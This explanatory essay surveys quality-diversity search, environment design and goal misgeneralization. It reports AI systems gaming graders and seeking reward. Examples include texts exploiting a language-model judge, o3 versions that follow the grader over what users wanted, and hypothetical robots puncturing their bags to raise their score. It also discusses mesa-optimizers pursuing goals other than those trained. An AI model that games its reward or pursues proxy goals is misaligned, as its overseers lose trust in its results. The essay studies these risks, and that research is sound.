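The most direct way to bring in human preference is to show people some candidates and breed from the ones they choose. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved pictures this way. When researchers later made some of those pictures the target of the same algorithm, the search failed to reproduce them. People can therefore recognise promising stepping stones that a score for resemblance to the target would miss. But they can't look at a million candidates, so later methods train a model of their preferences on a limited number of judgements.

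Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptors from judgements of similarity. An evaluator sees three candidates and says which of the second and third is more like the first. The system converts each candidate into a few numbers, z, and adjusts the conversion to reduce

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is distance and the evaluator chose the second candidate. This loss is zero once the third candidate is further from the first than the second is, by at least the margin m. The numbers then serve as descriptors for MAP-Elites. As the search finds better candidates, the system collects new judgements and updates the conversion, since the differences that matter among good candidates may not show up among random ones.

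Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the true descriptor was the position of the arm's tip. They simulated the judgements from the true positions. They measured success by the QD score, which adds up the best scores across all cells, rescaled to a maximum of 100. When they counted everything the search found, the learned descriptors scored 72.5, compared with 74.8 for the true positions and 53.0 for the best method without feedback. When they counted only the final archive, the learned descriptors scored 56.4, so the search had discarded some arm positions that the true descriptors would have kept.

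For image generation, a model trained on human data made the judgements. In a study with 50 people, participants preferred the more varied images from this method in 58.4% of responses. In 31.9%, they preferred a set selected for how well each image matched the prompt.

Similarity judgements show which differences people notice, but not which kinds of agent they want. If two agents look alike but have different goals, evaluators will call them similar and the search will probably put them in the same cell. Evaluators may also disagree. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which developed a similar method at the same time, leaves handling such disagreements to future work.

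### Letting a language model judge

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes new texts modelled on earlier ones, rates their quality and sorts them into cells. To sort stories by genre, for example, the system prompts the model to classify each story and uses the probabilities of its possible answers as the descriptor. The designer can therefore define a descriptor in a sentence of plain English.

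This method achieved higher QD scores than all the baselines on opinion pieces and short stories when the model rated the texts. The advantage was smaller when the human raters, who were the researchers and some colleagues, did so. Their ratings gave the method a QD score of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for repeatedly using one fixed prompt, and the fixed prompt's texts had higher average quality. Human and model ratings of quality mostly agreed, but the correlation dropped among texts the model had rated between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some of those texts exploited the model's preferences.

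The choice of descriptor also changed the stories in unintended ways. The stories were supposed to involve a spy and a politician. When the descriptor recorded which of the two was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the characters. A designer who sorts agents by one aspect of their behaviour could lose another in the same way.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for an agent to practise. The system first favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate on them is changing. This leaves many trivial tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. The language model is therefore told which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. The system then multiplies each boring task's sampling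 weight by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks show equal learning progress, this cuts the boring tasks' share of practice from 86% to about 0.6%.

The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. With OMNI, the agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks, compared with nine using learning progress alone and three when it sampled all tasks equally. Using the language model to judge which tasks were interesting worked nearly as well as using a perfect judge. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mostly easy to recognise as repetitions. A behaviour could also be interesting but undesirable, such as a new way to deceive a grader, so a designer would need to judge separately which behaviours are acceptable.

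*EliteReplay* (2026) applies such a check before an answer enters the archive. For each training question, a labeller proposes several possible approaches. The search prompts a language model to try the ones that have no solution yet and stores only answers that a verifier accepts, so unusual but wrong answers are left out. The search also aims each new variant at a particular cell, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites changes a parent at random and then determines which cell the copy belongs in.

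### The selective discovery problem

A designer may want the search to produce some kinds of agent and never produce others. Ecoffet and colleagues call this selective discovery. They propose a benchmark based on an earlier MAP-Elites experiment that evolved images to match many categories of object. The search would receive lists of wanted and forbidden categories. It would have to choose which cells to breed from so that it finds high-scoring images for the wanted categories and never finds one for a forbidden category. A simpler benchmark is to find as many novel robot behaviours as possible without ever running a robot that crashes into a wall. There appear to be no published results for either benchmark.

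Suppose we want a robot in the vacuum cleaner grid that cleans both floors with soft impacts, and we forbid robots that clean both floors with hard impacts. The first difficulty is that we usually don't know which cell a copy belongs in until we run it, so we can exclude a robot from the archive for falling only after it has fallen.

The second is that the forbidden cell may contain the stepping stone to the wanted one. Suppose a robot needs three changes to get downstairs safely. It must go over the edge, slow down before it does, and lower itself one step at a time. Each change appears in one copy in 100. A robot that slows down before falling still lands hard, but it survives longer and collects more dirt, so it replaces the robot already in the forbidden cell. If we always breed from the most advanced robot, we need about 300 copies on average to get all three changes, and about 200 of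 them fall.

Now suppose we delete every robot that falls. Slowing down at the stairs makes no difference to a robot that stays upstairs, so a copy with that change scores the same as its parent and we discard it. A single copy then needs all three changes at once, which happens about once in a million copies. One in 100 of that million goes over the edge, so about 10,000 robots fall, 50 times as many as when fallen robots could reproduce.

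Two experiments suggest that routes between cells matter in real searches. Mouret and Clune describe one in which searching for solutions to all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) reports that the performance of a related algorithm depends on parents producing offspring that win places in other cells. Neither experiment tested what happens when some cells are forbidden.

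Letting a new robot replace an occupant with an equal score might open a safer route. Robots upstairs could then pick up the changes needed to slow down and lower themselves before any of them went over the edge. In the adversarial version of MAP-Elites mentioned above, keeping mutations that didn't affect the score preserved stepping stones that seemed necessary for the best performance.

Favouring some cells as parents, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, may also make the search perform worse. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) favoured parents with features associated with offspring that stay in the archive for a long time. Moderate favouring did no better than choosing parents at random, and strong favouring lowered the QD score. They weren't trying to avoid forbidden cells, but strongly favouring safe cells could lower the score in a similar way.

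Some constrained methods keep candidates that break the rules. The method in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) has one archive for designs that meet the constraints and another for designs that don't, and it alternates between them when choosing parents. This preserves stepping stones and works well if only the final design has to be acceptable, but not if producing a forbidden candidate is itself harmful.

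Other methods discourage harmful behaviour with a reward. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, used gradients to train agents on the sum of a diversity reward and a learned human-preference reward. In a simulated room with hazardous areas, the resulting skills reached 98.5% of goals with a hazard score of 6.7 (lower is safer), compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for skills trained for diversity alone. Giving more weight to the preference reward made the skills safer but less diverse. The preferences in this test were simulated, and with only 40 of them the agents were about as unsafe as those trained without any. Even with plenty of feedback, the method reduced unsafe behaviour but did not eliminate it.

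*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) may be the closest published test of selective discovery. A simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in many directions while staying inside a safe zone. A learned model of the robot's movement predicted where each new gait would take it, and the robot tried only gaits the model predicted to be safe. Over 10,000 evaluations, the robot took an average of one step outside the zone, compared with 908 for ordinary quality-diversity search and about 1,040 for a version that used the model without the safety filter. The filter didn't reduce the variety or quality of the gaits. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (Smith, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2023), a real four-legged robot used the method to learn a range of gaits in two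 hours without supervision.

A model like this could simulate the vacuum cleaners' falls, so that the forbidden cell can still supply parents and only robots expected to land softly go down real stairs. But Lim and colleagues' task was easier than selective discovery in one respect, because they forbade places rather than kinds of gait. A gait that was unsafe near the edge of the zone was still allowed in the middle. Simulation also doesn't help when the design itself is dangerous, as with a recipe for a toxic molecule. To screen agents by their goals, a designer would need a model that predicts what an agent will pursue before anyone runs it, which is much harder than predicting where a robot's next few steps will take it.

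## Designing the environments agents evolve in

Scores and descriptors depend only on what an agent does in the search's environments, so neither can distinguish the dirt-seeking robot from the speck-seeking one on pale floors. The designer therefore has to find environments where different goals lead to different results, or choose a method that will generate them.

### Evolving obstacle courses with POET

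In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker together with the neural networks that controlled it. Five parameters describe a course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 if it falls. Reaching the end with at least 230 points counts as solving the course.

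Each course has its own network. POET starts with one flat course and one random network, and then repeats three operations:

1. Once a network scores 200 or more, its course can have offspring. POET makes copies of the course with changed obstacles, and each copy inherits the network. A new course joins the population only if its network scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial at that point. POET keeps up to 20 courses and retires the oldest.
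2. Each network improves on its own course through evolution strategies, with 512 variants per step.
3. From time to time POET tries each network on the other courses. If a visitor outscores the resident network, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The researchers trained new networks from scratch on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These networks learned to walk up to a serious obstacle and stand still, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. The scoring formula was the same for POET's walkers, so whether a walker learned to cross obstacles or stop in front of them depended on the courses it had trained on before.

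Training on a fixed sequence of gradually harder courses often worked for the easiest of POET's targets but fell well short of the harder ones. Transfer between courses seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers turned it off, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. In one case of transfer, a network on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy of it learned to stand and jump on a course with stumps, and POET then moved that copy back to the flat course. It eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the shuffling gait after the same amount of training. Each run made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's network with one from another course, and about half succeeded.

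The five parameters have maximum values, so this version of POET cannot invent a new kind of obstacle. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aimed to generate challenges without limit.

### From difficulty to regret

POET selects courses by difficulty, which reveals little about an agent's goals. A speck-tracking robot would collect almost nothing from a speckled carpet, so POET would reject the carpet as too hard unless some other robot could already clean it. An adversary that tried to minimise the robot's score would accept the carpet, but it would choose a locked, empty room over the carpet because the robot could collect nothing there.

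PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), avoids both problems by using regret. Regret is how much less an agent earns in an environment than the best possible agent would earn there. For an environment x and a policy π, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions,

G(π; x) = max V(π′; x) − V(π; x),

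where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. Nobody can collect dirt in the locked room, so the regret there is zero. If the best robot would collect 40 grams from the speckled carpet and the speck-tracker collects 5, the regret is 35.

The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates regret by training two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and comparing their scores. A third network designs environments to maximise the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. As the protagonist masters simple environments, this network has to produce more complex ones. PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random environments or against a score-minimising adversary. But the regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If both agents track specks, both do badly on the speckled carpet, and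 the estimated regret is close to zero.

Generating environments to suit the agent in this way is called unsupervised environment design. Some later methods replace regret with learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that learnability favours levels that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. A common measure is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes one such method, which runs the agent on a large batch of random levels, scores each level, and trains on a mixture of high-scoring and random levels. Learnability is easier to measure than regret, but it can overlook levels where the agent fails because it has the wrong goal. A speck-tracker that always fails on speckled carpet has p = 0, so the carpet gets the same score as an impossible room.

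Language models can write environments. In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor to OMNI, a model writes each environment as program code and a fixed judge decides which ones are interesting. *SPADE* (2026) trains the environment-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a form of regret as its reward and no fixed judge. SIMA 2, an agent based on Google's Gemini, practises in 3D worlds, some of which are generated by another model, Genie 3. Other models set its tasks and rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes agents that pair each task they generate with a program to check the result. These systems can produce far more varied situations than POET's five parameters allow. But when a model also writes the reward, each new environment may introduce a new scoring mistake.

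### How the mix of environments affects the goal

When two goals earn the same reward in every training environment, the one an agent acquires depends on which is easier to learn and on what the agent has learned before. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training neural networks to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then put each network in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

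Training had not prepared these networks for such choices, but their preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each network was enough to predict the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. A network trained on red crosses would therefore tend to pursue crosses more than red things, although the reward favoured neither.

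Brown and Young trained other networks on one object and then on a second. The networks kept their preferences for the first object's features even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, the network came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order could change its final preferences considerably. An earlier goal may therefore survive a revealing environment that a designer adds late in the search. In POET, each lineage passes through its own series of courses, so two agents that end up on the same course may have acquired different goals.

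### Cheese in the corner

Some training environments reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how rare these environments can be before they no longer affect what the agent learns. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, but the mouse could instead learn the proxy goal of reaching the corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse with the proxy goal will navigate skilfully to an empty corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

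They call an individual environment a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

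Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops within some margin ε of the maximum. Write V for the expected score on the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC.

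A mouse that pursues the proxy goal in every level loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the maximum, this mouse performs well enough for training to stop. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, it then loses more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows that such a mouse can meet the training criterion, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

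The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret. Here an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent has the most regret, and training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under that worst mix. Every policy π within ε of the minimum satisfies

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε

for every possible deployment mix. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A perfect agent would then have no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero and π has a regret of at most ε under any mix, including the deployment mix. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of more than C on some distinguishing level, which rules it out whenever C is at least ε. It doesn't matter how rare such levels were originally, because the adversary can choose nothing else. If the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could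 avoid.

### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of simulated maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with separate runs at zero and 100%. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

They compared domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn at random from the mix, with two regret-based methods. One, a robust form of prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. The regret-based methods used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from the best score it has achieved there. The exact one uses the best possible score, found by a program that solves each maze. That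 score is rarely available outside simple simulations.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | about 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | about 10% | Worked at some lower shares, but ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization |

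In nearly every case, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the original mix. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000.

The failure in the keys-and-chests task came from how regret was estimated in practice. The intended goal is to open chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Levels that distinguish opening chests from collecting keys have ten keys and only three chests. An agent rarely gets a high score on these levels by chance, so its best score so far understates what is possible, and the level appears to have little regret. ACCEL seems to have made this worse because editing levels let it follow the biased estimates further. Researchers are still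 looking for better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

The regret-based methods also depended on encountering a distinguishing level. Prioritized replay can only store levels that the original mix produces. In the main ACCEL experiments, edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In further experiments where edits could do this, ACCEL sometimes prevented misgeneralization even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

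### When the reward or the generator is wrong

The second theorem covers only the levels that the generator can produce. If no simulated house has a patterned carpet, the adversary can't choose one, and a speck-tracker can have zero regret throughout training. Code-writing models widen the range of possible environments, but someone still has to check whether that range includes situations that would separate the likely proxies from success. A designer could list those proxies by looking for features that always accompany success, such as dark dirt or cheese in a corner, and make sure the generator can vary each one separately.

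Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward reliably favours the intended goal in rare levels. I think this is the more dangerous assumption, because regret amplifies mistakes in the reward.

 

If a room lets the robot score 1,000 grams by puncturing its own bag and collecting the same dirt again, a robot that collects 40 grams there without this trick has a regret of 960, far more than in any normal room. The adversary would keep choosing that room until the robot learned to puncture its bag. Under a fixed random mix, the room might come up too rarely for the robot to learn the trick. High-regret levels are therefore worth inspecting before agents train on them, since each may reveal a proxy goal in the agent or an error in the score.

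### What carries over to evolved agents

The mice in these experiments learned by gradient-based reinforcement learning, and the search applied only to the levels. The second theorem still applies to evolved agents, because it concerns the finished policy, however it arose. The same guarantee holds for any search that brings an agent's worst-case regret below ε. But reaching that point may be harder with evolution, since selection can only favor variants that already score better.

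For evolved agents, drift plays a role similar to the margin ε. Suppose the number of offspring is proportional to the score, and a corner-seeking mouse scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing ones. If 0.5% of the test levels are distinguishing, a cheese-seeking mouse has an advantage of about 0.5%, which drift outweighs in a population of 100. If half the levels are distinguishing, the cheese-seeking mouse leaves twice as many offspring as the corner-seeking one. Raising the share of distinguishing levels should therefore help selection for the same reason that it helps gradient training.

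POET would give weaker protection, since each of its agents has to do well on only one course. A corner-seeker could survive indefinitely in a maze with cheese in the corner and spread to similar mazes. The search has to test each agent in every environment and judge it by its worst results to control worst-case regret. It also has to keep using the environments that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. POET retires its oldest courses, and mutation can bring a proxy back once the only environment that penalised it is gone.

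A varied archive of agents, such as that of MAP-Elites, should give a better estimate of regret than one agent's own record, unless the whole archive shares the same proxy goal. If any agent in the archive has achieved a certain score on a level, the best possible score is at least that high.

### How variety can favour seeking the score

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a reason for caution about making environments more varied, which has looked like an improvement so far. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

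Suppose a training budget allows 1,000 rounds of practice, split evenly across environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 100 rounds if there are ten environments, but only one round if there are 1,000. A habit that helps in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards and then doing it, gets all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler model of the same question, writes an agent's expected reward in one environment as

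pa + (1 − p)b,

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about how to get reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training pushes p up when a is greater than b. If reward-seeking transfers between environments and the specific skills don't, b rises slowly in each environment while every environment pushes p in the same direction. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided there are enough environments. The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the other skills.

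Varying the environments can remove one wrong goal and favour another. For example, one robot vacuum cleaner might seek dirt on the floor, another dark specks, and a third weight in the dust bag, which is what the score measures. In a kitchen with an open sugar bowl, only the third would empty the bowl, which would raise its score.

| Robot seeks | Pale floor | Speckled carpet | Kitchen with sugar bowl | Average |
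|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the floor | 40 g | 40 g | 40 g | 40 g |
| Dark specks | 40 g | 5 g | 40 g | 28 g |
| Weight in the bag | 40 g | 40 g | 65 g | 48 g |

The three robots tie on pale floors alone. When the carpet is added, the speck-seeker can no longer win, and adding the kitchen puts the weight-seeker ahead of the robot the owner wanted. A regret-based adversary would add these rooms in sequence, first training a speck-seeker on the carpet, where its regret is 35 grams, and then, once the robot had learned to seek dirt, moving on to the kitchen, where the regret is 25 grams.

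The owner can stop counting sugar, but then the dirt-seeker would again only tie with a robot that seeks whatever the score counts. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, seeking the score is a proxy goal that no level distinguishes from the training reward, because a policy that is optimal for the score is by definition optimal for that reward. Minimax regret therefore can't remove it. A designer could include misleading signs of what the grader rewards, which would penalise agents that trust those signs, but an agent that learned to recognise the real grader would still do well.

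It is less clear whether real training produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, so neither isolates the effect of variety. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also treats it as far from certain that such motivations will arise. One possible countermeasure is inoculation prompting, where the training instructions explicitly permit an exploit, so a model that uses it is still following instructions.

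The safest things for a designer to vary are those the agent's goal should ignore, such as floor colours, room layouts and the position of the cheese in a maze. These changes expose proxy goals without requiring a new scoring rule. New kinds of task usually need new graders, and each grader is another chance for agents to score higher by gaming it than by doing the task. It therefore makes sense to add new kinds of task more slowly, and to give agents enough practice on each to learn to score as well by doing the task.

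## Choosing where an agent's goal is stored

Varied environments can penalise a wrong goal, but selection can correct it only by changing what offspring inherit. A search can specify an agent's behaviour directly, or it can specify an inner reward or a learning rule from which behaviour develops during the agent's lifetime. This choice determines whether a designer can read the agent's goal from one of its parts, and whether fixing that part would also fix the goal.

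### Behaviour, inner reward or learning rule

Suppose three teams evolve robot vacuum cleaners. Team A evolves the controller, the network that turns camera images into wheel movements, and its robots never learn. Team B evolves an inner reward, such as one point for each dark speck that disappears, and every new robot learns to clean by trying to earn more of it. Team C evolves the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts a robot's controller after each experience, but the team supplies the reward.

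| What the search sets | Where to look for the goal | What the designer can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (team A) | Only in what the robot does across many situations | Which actions are possible, but not the goal |
| Inner reward (team B) | In the reward, then in the behaviour the robot learns from it | The reward |
| Learning rule (team C) | In the reward the team supplies, then in the trained robot | The reward, and the rule once the search ends |

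Behaviour can be hard to interpret even when the controller is tiny. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, evolved very small controllers for a simulated bacterium. A controller lasted 20 times as long near food, which gave it more chances to leave mutated copies. In one simulated world, the winners stayed close to moving food without using any sensors, although they appeared to steer towards it. They pushed backwards with a nearly constant force, which, combined with a built-in guidance system, kept them near the food. Shkolnikov confirmed this by showing that a blind constant push worked just as well.

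Team A's approach also wastes information. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) points out that evolution gets one number per lifetime, while a learner gets feedback from its senses all the time. Evolution can use that feedback by producing agents that turn it into their own reward. But learners perform badly at first and may learn the wrong thing. If the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, selection therefore tends to favour agents that are born with it, so a search that starts with team B's design can drift towards team A's.

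### Creatures that inherited their evaluations

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a world of this kind in 1991. Their creatures moved around a grid, looking for food and avoiding predators. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the two neural networks that each creature had. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was, and its weights never changed after birth. The action network chose the next move. It started with inherited weights and then learned. If the score rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat that move in a similar situation, and if the score fell, less likely.

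Ackley and Littman let creatures reproduce once they had stored enough energy, without scoring them. The creatures either copied their genes with mutations or combined them with a neighbour's. According to *GAs in Scientific Models*, a set of lecture notes, the genes encoded 84 weights at four bits each, so a creature's inherited goals and habits took up a total of 336 bits.

Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest. Those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original report gave no measures of statistical uncertainty and left out many settings. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps.

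| Population | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three main groups rank in the same order as in the original. But inheritance added only about 6% to the survival of populations that could already learn, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of learning than for that of evolved goals. The cap on run length may understate the benefit of inheritance, because 12% of the populations that evolved and learned were still alive at the end, compared with 9% of those that only learned.

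The inherited evaluations also changed over time. Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations the genes for judging food stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for the starting actions varied. Creatures had to learn to approach food, which required an evaluation network that rated being near food as good. Later, creatures inherited the habit of approaching food, and their inherited evaluations of food began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a population survive until evolution can make the learned behaviour innate. Nobody has fully analysed how strong the effect was.

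Mutation can quickly erode a goal that is no longer needed. If a lineage has a 0.2% chance per generation of losing the evaluation "food is good", and the loss doesn't affect survival or reproduction, only 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%, of lineages would still have it after 500 generations. A reversed evaluation would probably survive less well, since it would teach the creature to avoid food, but a missing one could spread unnoticed.

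A robot vacuum cleaner could lose its goal in the same way. If it inherits good cleaning habits, it may clean well even if its inner reward no longer tracks dirt. The fault would appear only when the robot moves to a house where its habits fail and it has to learn new ones. A designer who relies on an inherited reward should therefore keep testing agents in situations where they have to learn from it.

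### Why the best inner reward can differ from fitness

An inner reward can also depart from fitness because the departure is useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward for a given agent as the one that leads it to the highest fitness after learning:

r* = argmax E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens in a lifetime of learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and the average is over the environments the agent might be placed in. The search includes fitness as one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness and may do better.

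In one of their experiments, an agent gained fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, but drinking added no fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that outperformed the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small. Agents with a much larger penalty kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

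A later paper with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, has a more extreme case. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. It also plans as if its current view told it everything relevant, so it can't use the fact that it has just searched a corridor. Its reward for taking an action a in a state s is

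r = β_F φ_F + β_c (1 − 1/c).

The first feature, φ_F, is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The variable c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The weights β_F and β_c set how much eating and novelty count. The researchers measured how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
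| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When its reward was fitness, the bird got stuck because its model of the world led it to expect food where it had found food before. The best reward kept it searching. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, including short lives and poor models of the world.

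These results make an inner reward harder to interpret. Someone who read the bird's two weights might conclude that it cares mostly about novelty and hardly at all about food, even though this reward gets it the most food. A reward that compensates for a weakness can also become a fault once the weakness is gone. A bird with a good memory would only need to check the two corridors where the next worm could be, but a strong reward for novelty might make it wander instead.

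The two levels can differ even more, to the point that an agent's learning signal does not resemble the selection criterion. Nolfi and Floreano describe simulated animals that reproduced according to how much food they found but learned only to predict what their sensors would show next. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, yet these populations found more food than populations that did not learn.

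### The argument from human evolution

People are the best-known case of a search producing agents that want something other than what it selected for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer that another optimizer has produced, and used human evolution as an illustration. The argument runs roughly as follows:

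1. Natural selection kept genes according to how many copies they left, and applied this criterion for billions of years.
2. It eventually produced people, who form goals and plan how to reach them.
3. Most people do not try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Many use contraception, and few men try to donate to every sperm bank that would accept them.
4. A search can therefore select for one outcome consistently and still produce capable agents that pursue others.
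5. Training also selects AI systems by their results, so a capable AI system could end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

Later writers drew stronger conclusions. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the human case as evidence that optimising for an exact, simple criterion does not, by default, produce agents that pursue it. Nate Soares added that the gap between the criterion and what agents pursue can widen as they become more capable, as it did when people invented sweets and contraceptives.

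Quintin Pope accepts that people don't pursue genetic fitness but rejects drawing conclusions about AI training from this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and later essays, he argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. The genome sets up the brain's learning machinery and some simple reward circuits, and each person then learns values from experience. The brain updates itself an enormous number of times in a lifetime, and the genes cannot inspect or correct what it learns. Gradient training, by contrast, changes the network that will act, example after example. Pope thinks AI training is more like the way a person's reward circuits shape their values.

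Pope also objects to comparing ancestral people with modern ones, because they are different learners with different experiences. A modern person who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it, rather than by forming tastes on the savannah and carrying them unchanged into the modern world.

The evolutionary argument is right that selecting for an outcome doesn't make the outcome a goal. Singh and colleagues explain why the difference between what evolution selected for and what animals value was more than bad luck. An animal that doesn't know what genes are, and lives only a few decades, leaves more descendants if it values food and sex than if it tries to value descendants. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, made the same point. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its descendants directly, and intermediate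 desires help only because no animal has that understanding.

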